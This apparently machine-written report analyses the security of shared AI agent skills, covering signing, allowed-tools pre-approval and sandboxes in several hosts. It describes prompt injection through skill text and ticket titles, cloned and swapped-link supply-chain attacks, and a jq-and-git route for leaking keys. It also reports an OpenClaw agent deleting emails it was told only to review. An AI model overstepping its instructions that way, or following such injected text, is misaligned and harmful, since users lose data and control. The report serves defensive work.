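# Signing, permission manifests and provenance records for shared agent skills

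## What a shared skill is and what its defences must answer

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. The agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and contact websites through a program called the host, such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. A skill might contain the steps for filling in a PDF form and a script that finds the form's fields.

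Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, so the same folder can work in many hosts. People share skills through registries, public catalogues such as ClawHub and skills.sh. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a million skills on skills.sh alone. A skill's publisher is whoever releases it, whether a company or a bare account. The format itself gives users no way to check who a publisher is, or whether a folder still holds what its publisher released.

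### The folder and how it loads

A skill is a folder that needs only one file, SKILL.md, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what the skill does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). Optional header fields include an experimental list of pre-approved tools. The instructions follow the header, in ordinary prose with no set form. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and anything else the author wants to include.

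Take an invented skill called release-notes, which drafts the announcement that goes out with each new version of a piece of software. Its folder looks like this:

```
release-notes/
├── SKILL.md
└── scripts/
    └── collect.py
```

And its SKILL.md reads:

```
---
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from a project's history.
  Use when the user asks for release notes or a changelog.
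---
Run scripts/collect.py to list the changes since the last release.
Group them into new features and fixes, then draft the notes.
```

The script, collect.py, needs to do only two things for its task. It reads the project's history in Git, the system that records each change to the code, and it contacts one web service, the team's issue tracker, to look up the title of every ticket that the changes mention.

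Hosts load a skill in stages to save room in the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic calls this design progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the host gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, which takes roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). If the user then asks for release notes, the model matches the request to the description of the release-notes skill and reads the rest of its SKILL.md, which is ideally under 5,000 tokens. The model opens a reference file or runs a script only when the task requires it. If the user asks for help with a spreadsheet instead, the model reads only the name and description of release-notes.

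This arrangement is efficient but complicates security. The description reaches the model before any request, even if nobody ever uses the skill. Hostile text in the header can therefore take effect through installation alone, as Li and colleagues point out, so the header needs closer review than the body. Most hosts also let the model decide when a skill is relevant, according to the Agent Skills guide for host developers, and the model bases that decision on wording the publisher chose. Scripts raise the opposite problem because, according to Anthropic's documentation, a script's code never enters the context window when the model runs it. The model sees only what collect.py printed and has to trust that the script did nothing harmful.

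### Two channels, one set of rights

A skill acts through both code that a computer runs and text that a model follows. The text alone can do damage, because the model can run commands and read files itself. If someone added a line to the SKILL.md of release-notes asking for the contents of the team's password file in an appendix, the passwords could end up in the draft without any change to collect.py. A model might well refuse such a crude request, but Li and colleagues note that models respond differently to identical attacks.

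Both channels use inherited rights, meaning the files, credentials and network access that a skill can use because the agent already has them. On a personal computer the host normally runs under the user's account, so any program it starts can open whatever the user can open. Without further limits, collect.py can read the keys that log the user in to other machines as easily as it reads the Git history. The skill's text can lead to the same access because the model follows it using tools that the host has already provided. Neither channel requires a software flaw. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, also includes the agent's logged-in sessions, which let a malicious skill act on an outside service as the user.

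Li and colleagues let *A* be the set of all actions available to the agent, and *D* the subset that a skill declares in its description and header. A user who installs release-notes has *D* in mind, which here means reading the history and contacting the tracker, but actually grants *A*. Every installed skill can also take the actions in *A* \ *D*, because the specification does not require *D* to be complete or hosts to enforce it. The grant persists across sessions and attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version, so altered instructions inherit the old approval.

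The size of *A* depends on the host. According to Anthropic's documentation in December 2025, skills had no network access when they ran through the Claude API, the company's service for developers, but in Claude Code they had the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Claude Code has since added optional file and network isolation. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a catalogue of risks from a software-security community, describes skills as running with the agent's full privileges. That fairly describes a common local set-up, but not the skill format itself.

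Researchers have demonstrated attacks through both a skill's code and its text. In December 2025 a team at the security company Cato Networks built a skill that posed as a GIF converter. Its script downloaded and ran real ransomware while returning ordinary output to the model. Li and colleagues report that other researchers redirected an agent with three lines of text. Actual attackers tend to combine the two methods. In research for the security firm Snyk, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. All the confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which is text written to make a model act against its user's wishes. (OWASP, citing Snyk, wrongly gives the share that combined both as 100%.) Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the text prepares an agent to accept code that a person would normally reject.

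The text channel looks harder to defend. A well-built database query keeps commands separate from data, so a customer's name cannot run as a command to delete a table. Li and colleagues observe that a skill has no such separation, because SKILL.md is meant to consist of instructions. To tell a planted instruction from an intended one, a host would need an independent account of what the skill is for, and the publisher's one- or two-sentence description is a poor substitute.

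### When a defence can act

Researchers divide a skill's life cycle differently. Li and colleagues use four phases, while Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use seven, several of which concern how an agent arrives at a useful procedure. The stages that matter for defences are writing, publishing, installing, loading, running and updating.

When writing release-notes, the author can fix the exact version of every package that collect.py uses and record how the skill was made. The registry can inspect the folder at publication and reject it. Users can look inside the folder when they install the skill, which may be the last time they are asked for approval. Before loading the skill, a host can compare the folder with what the user approved. Agent Skills also advises hosts to consider loading a project's own skills only if the user has marked that project as trusted. Without that check,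 opening a stranger's project can be enough to give the model the stranger's instructions.

Once the skill is running, a defence can watch and limit what it does instead of predicting its behaviour from its contents. An update repeats much of the sequence, but existing users' approval of the old version is still in place when the new one is published. Withdrawal offers even less protection, because a skill is a folder of plain files that people copy, and deleting the registry's listing does not remove the copies.

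### Five dangers

The most obvious danger is a malicious publisher who writes a harmful skill and gives it an attractive description. This takes little effort. On ClawHub in early 2026, publishers needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, and investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

A hijacked publisher is an honest one who has lost control of an account or a signing key. The attacker inherits the publisher's reputation and can deliver a harmful version as a routine update to people who already trust the skill. None of the seven incidents that Li and colleagues collected depended on such a takeover. The threat still seems worth worrying about, mostly because these attacks have a long record on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

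In an altered-copy attack, somebody passes off a changed version of a skill as the original, while the original publisher has lost nothing. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how, in July 2026, an attacker cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a look-alike organisation name. The copies appeared on skills.sh on 5 July and were at first identical to the originals. They gathered installs for six days before the attacker added malicious setup instructions. By 2 August the displayed counters added up to more than 1.7 million installs. That total covers a whole family of related skills, and one user can install several, so it is not the number of victims, which Zenity Labs does not know. The platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, though copied instructions may survive elsewhere.

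Outside content that a skill relies on can also change after review, even if the skill itself does not. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports a June 2026 experiment by the security firm AIR, whose skill told agents to follow setup documentation at a link that AIR controlled. The link first led to genuine Google documentation. After the skill had passed review and people had installed it, AIR swapped in a page that told agents to download and run a script, which by design collected only an email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. No other source confirms that figure, and AIR was launching a skill marketplace, but others have demonstrated the method independently. Software packages can change in the same way. If collect.py requested the newest version of a package, whoever controlled that package could make it harmful after reviewers had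 finished with release-notes.

Finally, a skill written without malice can still have too much access. OWASP gives the example of a database skill that holds an administrator's credentials. An attacker uses prompt injection to make it wipe live data. The release-notes skill has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the team lets the public file tickets, anyone can put instructions to the model in a ticket title. The script will fetch that title, and the agent that reads it has all of its user's rights.

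### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Several of the defences rely on basic cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or folder. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a value usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. To fingerprint a folder, a tool can hash each file and then hash the list of file names and results. The fingerprint needs to cover the whole folder. OWASP's sample code for verifying a skill checks only one text file, so if that file were SKILL.md, an attacker could rewrite collect.py without being detected.

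Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a skill, identified by a hash, a commit (a saved point in a project's Git history) or a fixed release. It guards against unnoticed changes, but a hash doesn't show who published the skill. A user who gets both the skill and its hash from an attacker can confirm only that the download arrived intact.

A signature links a skill to its publisher. The publisher's software generates a private key and a mathematically related public key, then computes the signature from the private key and the skill's contents or their hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these contents. A thief who takes over the publisher's registry account without the private key can upload an altered release-notes skill but cannot produce a valid signature for it. A thief who also has the private key can sign the altered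 skill, and it will pass the check.

A signature alone does not show whose key made it. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a company or a web domain, signed by an authority that the user's software already trusts. With certificates, a host can start from the keys of a few authorities instead of collecting one from every publisher. The authority confirms the name but not its owner's honesty, so the look-alike organisation in the Paperclip case could, in principle, have obtained a valid certificate for its own look-alike name. A signature on a folder also does not cover anything that the skill fetches later. Li and colleagues note that in AIR's experiment, a hash of the skill's own files would have stayed the same throughout.

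The other defences deal with what a skill contains, what it is supposed to need and what it can reach when it runs.

| Defence | How it works | Question it answers |
| - | - | - |
| Scanner | A tool examines a skill's text and code before installation | Does this skill show signs of danger? |
| Formal check | A tool analyses mathematically what the skill's code can do | Can the code go beyond what the skill declares? |
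| Pinning | The host or installer accepts one exact version | Is this the version that someone approved? |
| Signature with certificate | The publisher signs, and an authority links the key to a name | Who signed this, and has it changed since? |
| Permission manifest | The publisher lists, in machine-readable form, the files, programs, hosts, tools and secrets that the skill needs | What is this skill supposed to need? |
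| Sandbox | A restricted environment blocks access from outside the program | What can this skill reach, whatever it tries? |
| Provenance record | Data states a skill's source and how it was produced; when the party that vouches for the statement signs it, it is an attestation | Where did this skill come from, and who or what wrote it? |

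## October to December 2025: a common format with a list of pre-approved tools

Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, warned in two sentences that the feature lets Claude run code, so users should "stick to trusted sources". On 18 December the company published the format as an open standard. Mahesh Murag, an Anthropic product manager, told VentureBeat that the standard came with a specification and a reference SDK, a kit of code for developers who want to support skills.

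In *Agent Skills*, Simon Willison (2025) praised the specification as "deliciously tiny" but also found it "quite heavily under-specified". One of his two examples of under-specification was the only field related to permissions. By 20 December, OpenAI had added skills to its Codex documentation. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic has since handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation.

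### Six header fields

The header of a SKILL.md file can have six fields, and only the name and description are compulsory.

| Field | What the author writes | What a cautious user learns |
| - | - | - |
| name | Lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens, matching the folder's name | A label that another publisher can also use |
| description | What the skill does and when to use it | The publisher's own account of its purpose |
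| license | A licence, or the name of a file containing one | The terms of use |
| compatibility | Up to 500 characters on what the skill requires, such as Git or internet access | A hint about network use, in free text |
| metadata | Any extra labels and values, such as an author and version | Whatever the publisher typed |
| allowed-tools | A string of tools, separated by spaces | Which actions may run without a prompt |

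The compatibility field is the closest thing to a statement of a skill's external requirements, but Claude Code accepts the field and does nothing with it, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. The metadata field can name an author, but an impostor can enter the same name. No field is meant for a hash, a signature or a list of the files and websites a skill uses.

The official checking tool, skills-ref, tests whether a skill's header is valid and follows the naming rules. GitHub's publishing command, *gh skill publish*, makes similar checks before it releases a skill. A skill with a valid header and name can pass both even if it sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

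Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, an older and stricter design that OpenAI offered from 2023 to April 2024. Each plugin had a manifest that listed its operations and the type of data each one took, and ChatGPT could call only the listed operations. The code ran on the provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed plugins before they entered its store. Few developers or users adopted plugins, partly because writing the manifest required programming. Anyone who can write instructions can write a skill, but because those instructions are free-form, the host has no precise rules to enforce.

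### The allowed-tools field

Suppose the author of release-notes adds this line to the header:

```
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Read
```

In Claude Code, the Bash tool runs commands on the computer, and Read opens files. The brackets limit the first entry to commands that begin with git. With this line, a model using release-notes can list the project's recent changes or open a file without asking the user.

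The specification describes the field's value as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". It labels the field experimental and notes that support may vary between hosts. It does not list tool names, define the bracket syntax or set a rule for tools left out of the field.

Skill authors and hosts have differed even over how to punctuate the tool list. The specification calls for a single string, and GitHub's publishing command checks for one. Claude Code also accepts commas, or a list with one tool per line. Trail of Bits, a security firm, used the list form in its public skills. *Fix allowed-tools to use spec-compliant space-delimited strings*, by the GitHub user jonathanhefner, proposed converting all 23 files to strings. Anthropic's examples include the entry `Bash(git add *)`, which would break into three pieces if a host split the string at every space.

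In Claude Code, the approval starts when the user or the model invokes the skill and ends when the user sends the next message. The skill's instructions stay in the context window after that, so the model may keep following them under the usual permission checks. If the user has told Claude Code to block a command or always ask about it, a skill's header cannot override that.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line host, treats the field similarly. According to GitHub, it runs the listed tools without confirmation and asks before using others. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* adds that Copilot always reads files and runs read-only commands without asking. GitHub's example calls the command tool "shell", while Anthropic's examples call it "Bash". The specification does not set a standard name, so an author who wants the same approvals on every host has to test each one.

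Support has also varied among Anthropic's products. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that the field worked only in Claude Code's command-line program, not in its Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. Li and colleagues still describe this difference, but Anthropic had extended the field to the SDK by November 2026.

### Approval without a limit

In Claude Code, the allowed-tools field lists the tools that the agent can use without a prompt while a skill is active. Despite the field's name, tools that are not on the list remain available.

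| The agent, using release-notes, tries to | List as pre-approval | List as a limit |
| - | - | - |
| List recent changes with git log | It runs without a prompt | It runs |
| Run collect.py with Python | The user's settings decide, and the host may ask | The host refuses |
| Open the user's private login key with Read | It runs without a prompt, unless the user has blocked that file | It runs, because Read is on the list |

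The field removes the approval prompt for some of the actions available to the agent but leaves the set of available actions, which Li and colleagues call *A*, unchanged. A skill without the field can take the same actions but interrupts the user more often. Since the publisher writes the list, a malicious publisher has an incentive to pre-approve more tools than the skill needs. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access to tools.

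Anthropic's documentation once encouraged readers to treat `allowed-tools` as a restriction. An older Chinese edition has a heading that translates as "restrict tool access with allowed-tools". Its example is a "safe file reader" that lists only tools for reading and searching, and it recommends the field for security-sensitive work. In March 2026 the software company Red Hat still described the field as a way to limit an agent's tools and so reduce the damage from prompt injection. Under the behaviour Anthropic now documents, a user who followed that advice would get fewer permission prompts but no new protection.

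Claude Code has a disallowed-tools field that takes tools away, but it is Anthropic's own extension. The claude.ai upload service rejects any header with fields beyond the six standard ones, so an author who wants to share a skill there must delete the restriction but can keep the pre-approvals. Claude Code also ignores field names it does not recognise and reports no error. Although misspelling allowed-tools only causes a few extra prompts, misspelling disallowed-tools removes the restriction.

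Pre-approval matters most for another Claude Code extension, which lets an author mark a command in SKILL.md with an exclamation mark. Claude Code runs the command and inserts the output before the model reads the skill, so the model sees only the output. Claude Code never prompts the user about these commands at that stage. In auto mode, it makes its own checks. In other modes, it abandons the skill unless the user's rules or the skill's own allowed-tools line permits the command. The same publisher can therefore write both the command and its approval. Users can turn the feature off, and Claude Code never runs these commands on a user's own machine for skills downloaded from a claude.ai account.

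### What a tool's name leaves out

Even if a host treated the list as a strict limit, release-notes could still do a great deal. The entry Read covers every file the user can open. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, separate rules are needed to keep Claude Code's file tools out of folders such as the one that holds login keys.

Bash(git:*) is hardly narrower. A git push command can send a project to any server that will accept it, and the pattern matches whatever address follows. Git also starts other programs. A commit, for example, can trigger hooks, which are scripts stored with the project's Git data, and the pattern covers only the command the agent typed. Git can log in to the server with the user's saved credentials, so the push goes out under the user's name.

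The specification's example adds a third entry, Bash(jq:*), for a program that extracts values from data files. jq also has a built-in function that prints the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys for online services. An agent limited to the three tools in the example could read those keys with jq, put them in a commit message and send them elsewhere with Git.

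Authors can name a command more exactly. Claude Code lets a header pre-approve a single bundled script by its location, which for release-notes would look like this:

```
allowed-tools: Bash(${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/collect.py *)
```

The user then knows which program will run without a prompt, but not what it will do. The rule identifies the script by its path, not its version, so collect.py stays approved even if it is altered.

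Permission manifests and sandboxes address these gaps. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, permissions in Claude Code determine when Claude asks for approval, while the sandbox, which is off by default, determines what the programs Claude starts can access. Li and colleagues add that without a declaration of what a skill needs, it is hard to judge whether a sandbox's limits suit it.

### What vendors asked of users

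Vendors left most of the checking to users, and their advice has changed little since the launch. GitHub tells users to pre-approve its command tool only if they have reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trust the source. A downloaded skill may already have the approval in its header, so a user who doubts the skill has to open SKILL.md and delete the approval. Microsoft's *Use Agent Skills in VS Code* advises people to check the publisher, source and included files before they install a skill from its marketplace. Red Hat recommends reading the code of untrusted skills, more carefully when the task is more important, and reviewing each new version. In March 2026, Red Hat knew of no widely known effort to sign skills.

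Hosts also ask users for trust directly, but usually in a folder or server rather than a particular skill. At the start of a session, Copilot CLI asks whether the user trusts the files in the current folder and its subfolders. According to GitHub, the answer can apply to that session only or to future ones as well. VS Code has an experimental feature that loads skills from MCP servers, which are programs that supply tools to agents through a shared protocol. Before loading any instructions from a server, it asks the user to allow them for the session, allow them always, decline for now or decline permanently. The choice covers the whole server, so "always" appears to include skills that the server adds or changes later.

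One of these checks has since become weaker in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, a project skill's pre-approvals took effect only after the user accepted a trust prompt for the folder. By November, Claude Code applied them even in non-interactive runs in folders the user had never trusted. Anthropic now advises people to review a repository's allowed-tools lines before running Claude Code there. Organisations can also set Claude Code to ignore the field in project and personal skills.

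The release-notes skill has only a few lines of instructions and a short script, so a competent programmer reading it would probably notice code that opened a login key or contacted a second website. Reading should catch a fair amount of crude malware. But many people who use skills are not programmers, and the format appeals to them partly because they don't have to be.

Even programmers can't review what a web page will say after somebody replaces it, as AIR did in its experiment. If collect.py downloads other packages, they have to inspect those as well. Li and colleagues also point out that reading a skill's instructions does not reveal everything a model will do with them across all possible requests.

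A careful reading also covers only the current version of a skill. Claude Code picks up edits to SKILL.md during a session, without a restart. It checks skills stored in a claude.ai account for changes about every ten minutes while the user is working. This helps people who are improving their own skills, but the model may later follow text that the user has not read.

The advice to "stick to trusted sources" is still sensible for someone who gets a skill directly from a company they know. It works less well in a public registry, where the user first has to find out who the source is. Many of the people who installed the look-alike Paperclip skills in July 2026 presumably thought they were following this advice.

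### The specification in December 2026

The specification's security content has barely changed in the year since publication. Agent Skills described the value of allowed-tools as a "space-delimited list" in February 2026 and as a "space-separated string" by October. The field was still experimental, and the header still had six fields, none of them for permissions, signatures or provenance. In late November, Anthropic's upload service accepted only those six fields.

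Li and colleagues count the unenforced declaration among the faults that incremental changes cannot fix. A single host can do better, as Claude Code does with `disallowed-tools`, but a publisher cannot rely on other hosts to do the same.

Hosts can use the metadata field to store properties that the specification does not define. A publisher could list permissions there, which would work in any host that had adopted the same convention. A hash of the whole skill folder is harder to include, because writing it into SKILL.md would change the folder and the hash would no longer match.

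## Late 2025 onward: running bundled scripts in a sandbox

A host can limit what a skill's script can do without the publisher's help. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, the same month it launched skills, according to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor. OpenAI's Codex also runs commands in a sandbox by default.

Claude Code checks its permission rules before a command starts, based on little more than the command's text. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the script runs, so the limits hold, as Anthropic puts it, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

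### How a sandbox confines a script

Suppose a user on Linux has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and asks for release notes. The model reads SKILL.md and issues a command to run collect.py. The host runs the script through bubblewrap, a tool that limits which parts of the computer a program can access. On a Mac, the host would use Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system.

Like any program, collect.py opens files through the operating system, which checks each file's location against the sandbox's rules and either opens the file or returns an error. By default, the script can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, so it can't overwrite the user's photos if they are stored elsewhere.

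The script also has no direct access to the network. On Linux, it runs in its own network namespace, a separate set of network connections, which here has no direct link to the outside. Its traffic must go through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. When collect.py looks up a ticket, the proxy checks the tracker's hostname against a list of allowed hosts. That list starts empty, so under the ordinary permission settings Claude Code prompts the user about the tracker the first time. This setup breaks some legitimate tools. Anthropic notes that most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to a host on the list.

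To list the recent changes, collect.py starts Git, which inherits the same limits. *Beyond permission prompts*, the Anthropic post that introduced the sandbox, describes restrictions that also cover any script, program or subprocess a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same inheritance in Codex for Git, package managers and test runners. A malicious script therefore can't avoid the limits by handing its work to a second program.

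Scripts cannot write to some files in the project folder. Claude Code blocks changes to its own settings, skill folders, and Git hooks, because a script that could edit them might later give itself more access. Codex makes the project's whole Git folder read-only, along with the folder where it looks for the project's skills, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to list them or block a wider area, such as their home folder. Until they do, collect.py can still open a private login key, and only the network limit keeps the script from sending it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample Codex profile that blocks reads across the disk,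 except for the project folder and the system files that common tools need.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to regain network access.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt restrict programs that run directly on the user's system. A container gives the agent its own files and network rules but shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a second computer. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation of these and recommends it where a security policy requires a separate kernel.

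| Approach | What it isolates | What it costs the user |
| - | - | - |
| Operating-system sandbox around commands | Each shell command and the programs it starts | Little setup, but some tools fail, and the agent's other tools stay outside |
| Operating-system sandbox around the whole host | All the agent's local tools, as well as its commands | A list of every folder and website that the host itself needs |
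| Container | The host and everything it runs, apart from the shared kernel | An image to maintain, plus decisions about which folders and credentials to put inside |
| Virtual machine | The host and everything it runs, with a separate kernel | A second system to run, plus the same decisions about folders and credentials |

OWASP's catalogue has sample code for the container approach. It starts a small Linux container with no network, places a skill's script inside and stops waiting for it after 30 seconds. The container receives only the script, so collect.py would find no Git history to read. To make release-notes work, the team would have to share the project folder with the container, and a harmful script could then read that folder too.

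Most of the effort in using a container or virtual machine goes into choices of this kind. Starting one may take little time. Docker advertises that its product, which runs agents in very small virtual machines, is ready in seconds. But a stronger boundary does not protect what the user puts inside it. Anthropic warns that allowing outgoing traffic can leak any data the agent can read, and that giving the agent a writable copy of the project lets it change the code.

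Red Hat suggests running the scripts in skills in containers or similar isolation, with restricted outgoing traffic, and mentions Linux's built-in restrictions and Firecracker, a system for small virtual machines. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, written for developers who build their own agents, recommends isolated computing, such as virtual machines, and a separate environment for users or workloads that must not share data. For skills, that would mean running release-notes in a separate environment from a skill that handles the company's payroll.

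### Defaults in the main hosts

OWASP lists weak isolation among its ten main risks and rates it High. The risk it describes covers hosts that run skills with the agent's own access because a sandbox is unavailable, optional or off by default. OWASP recommends isolating skills in containers by default and giving each skill its own process space. It also recommends that running skills directly on the computer require a deliberate choice and that the risk be documented.

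| Host | Default | What the sandbox covers | How finely users can set limits |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code | Off | Shell commands and the programs they start | By user, project or session; in one mode, allowed hosts can differ for each command |
| Codex | On, with no network access | Commands and built-in file operations | By named profile, which applies to the session |
| OpenClaw | Off | Commands and file tools, with an optional sandboxed browser | For all agents or for one agent |

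Codex's defaults come closest to what OWASP recommends, although on a user's computer its sandbox relies on the operating system instead of a container. The sandbox also works on Windows, where Claude Code runs commands without one unless the user installs a Linux environment. If a sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the command unprotected unless the user or an administrator has configured it not to. According to OpenAI, Codex on a Mac does not run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits.

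OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so tools run directly on the user's computer. If the user turns it on without choosing a type, OpenClaw uses a Docker container, according to OpenClaw. The Gateway, OpenClaw's central process, stays outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but says it limits the damage when the model makes a mistake.

OWASP asserts that most OpenClaw users never set up the container, but gives no figure. It cites SecurityScorecard, a security-ratings company, which found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet in February 2026. That exposure is serious but mostly a separate problem, because a sandbox around collect.py does not stop strangers from contacting the agent itself. A Microsoft advisory from the same month, which OWASP also quotes, is more relevant to skills. Microsoft advised people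 to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting credentials and to keep it off ordinary workstations.

NVIDIA offers a separate product, OpenShell, for controlling how agents run. In a post about its verified skills, NVIDIA says OpenShell and a related product provide sandboxed execution, controlled access to files and networks, and rules for sensitive actions. The post does not describe OpenShell's defaults, the tools it covers or any way to limit a single skill, so OpenShell is hard to compare with the other three.

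The main published measurement is of convenience. TrueFoundry reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. People may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, which is also part of OpenAI's case for sandboxing. But the figure doesn't show how many harmful scripts the sandbox would stop, or how much damage they could still do.

### Limits for one skill

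In these hosts, a sandbox usually belongs to a session or an agent, and every skill that runs there shares it. If a user allows access to a database host for one skill, collect.py may be able to reach the database too. Claude Code can save an approved host for future sessions in the same project, without tying it to the skill that first needed it.

Claude Code comes closer to limiting network access for a single skill in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. The agent can attach a list of hosts to a single command, and the second model reviews both together. If it approves, the command can reach those hosts only until it finishes running. Claude could run collect.py with access to the tracker, then run the next skill's script without it. But the agent writes the list for each run, so the user has no fixed list of hosts that the release-notes skill may contact.

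OpenAI's developers tried a more direct approach. According to *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex source, Celia Chen added code to Codex in February 2026 that let a skill list network and file permissions in an optional settings file. Enforcement was planned for later. A later version of *Agent IDE* shows that by early March, a skill's permissions affected the sandbox for its scripts only if the list was not empty. Another change then made Codex add the listed permissions to those the session already had. The list could therefore be used to request more access but not to limit it, much as with allowed-tools.

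OpenAI's guide to skills describes the same settings file with sections for appearance, invocation and tool dependencies, but none for permissions. Codex has a separate approval category for skill scripts, so a user can automatically reject all such requests while still answering others. In OpenClaw, a user could approximate a limit for the release-notes skill by giving it its own agent. Host-enforced rules for individual skills came with the permission manifests of June 2026.

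### The release-notes script under three settings

The original version of collect.py needs access to the project's history and the issue tracker. The comparison below assumes that an attacker has replaced it with a harmful version and that the sandbox works as intended.

| Setting | Honest script | Harmful script |
| - | - | - |
| No network, workspace files only | Lists the changes but cannot look up ticket titles | Can read, alter or delete project files, but cannot send them out directly |
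| One permitted host, workspace files only | Works fully | Can also send project data to the tracker and misuse the access it has there |
| Full user rights | Works fully | Can read and change anything the user can, and contact any website |

#### No network and workspace files only

Here the script can read and write in the project folder and use the system files that Python and Git need. The user gets release notes with bare ticket numbers. For this setting, a Claude Code user has to turn on the sandbox, block reads elsewhere and refuse network requests. Codex already blocks network access, but the user needs a rule such as OpenAI's sample to limit reads.

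This setting would have stopped the script in the GIF converter that Cato Networks built from downloading ransomware, because the script would have had no network access. An attacker who put the ransomware in the skill's folder could still encrypt the project, but not the user's other documents.

Developers sometimes leave passwords in a project folder's settings files, and a harmful collect.py could read them. It could also delete a day's uncommitted work or insert a flaw into code that the team later ships to customers. OpenAI recommends committing changes to Git often and reviewing them before use, which makes such damage easier to find and undo. Codex makes the Git folder read-only, so the script can't destroy earlier commits. Claude Code protects Git's hooks and settings but normally leaves the rest of that folder writable.

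Blocking the network also doesn't guarantee that data stays in the sandbox. Whatever collect.py prints goes to the model, which uses it to write the release notes. A harmful version of the script could add a password to the list of changes, and the team might publish it. Prompts and the files Claude reads also go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox, as Anthropic points out.

#### One permitted host

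The honest script can fetch its ticket titles if the user allows access to the tracker. In Claude Code, the user can add the tracker to the allowed hosts and turn on a strict mode that blocks all others without asking. In Codex, turning on network access alone allows connections to every destination, so the user must also turn on the proxy and list the tracker there.

The proxy would stop a harmful collect.py from sending files to an attacker's own website, but if the public can file tickets, the script could paste project files into a new ticket and the attacker could read them there. OpenAI cautions that its domain rules limit where traffic can go but don't ensure that an allowed destination is trustworthy. The problem is worse if the team keeps its tickets on a large shared site. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a route for stolen data, since the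 same domain serves many other people's projects.

A script that connects to a private tracker needs an access token, a secret string that identifies the user to the service, and a harmful version of the script could copy it. Claude Code can mask the token so that the script receives only a placeholder. The proxy then substitutes the real token on requests to hosts that the user has chosen. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the script's traffic, which requires an experimental setting.

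Masking prevents the script from learning the token but not from using it. If the token allows its holder to close or delete tickets, a harmful collect.py can do so through the proxy, so the team would do better to create a read-only token. Codex's cloud version is stricter with secrets, making them available during setup, when it installs the software a task needs, and removing them before the agent starts work. A harmful script then can't get the token, but an honest one can't log in to a private tracker either.

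An agent can misuse permitted access without any attacker. OWASP reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, but it deleted large numbers of emails before it was stopped. Limiting which files and hosts the agent could reach would not have helped much, because it needed access to the mail server to review the inbox.

#### Full user rights

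Claude Code and OpenClaw run collect.py without a sandbox unless someone has turned one on. A harmless version of the script then works without configuration, but a harmful one can copy login keys, read private documents, encrypt the user's files and send what it finds to any website. It can also alter the agent's settings or other skills, so deleting the release-notes skill may not end the attack.

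For release-notes, the second setting seems the best of the three. It requires a few lines of configuration from the user and keeps a harmful script away from most of what is worth stealing. The first would suit a team that doesn't need ticket titles.

### The agent's other tools

All three settings cover what collect.py can do as a program, but they do not necessarily limit what the model can do when it follows the instructions in SKILL.md. In Claude Code, the built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules and run outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, a sandbox rule that blocks reading a file does not stop the Read tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts does not limit the web-fetching tool.

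The release-notes header pre-approves Read. A user who has blocked collect.py from opening a private login key therefore also needs a rule in the permission settings to keep the model from opening the same file.

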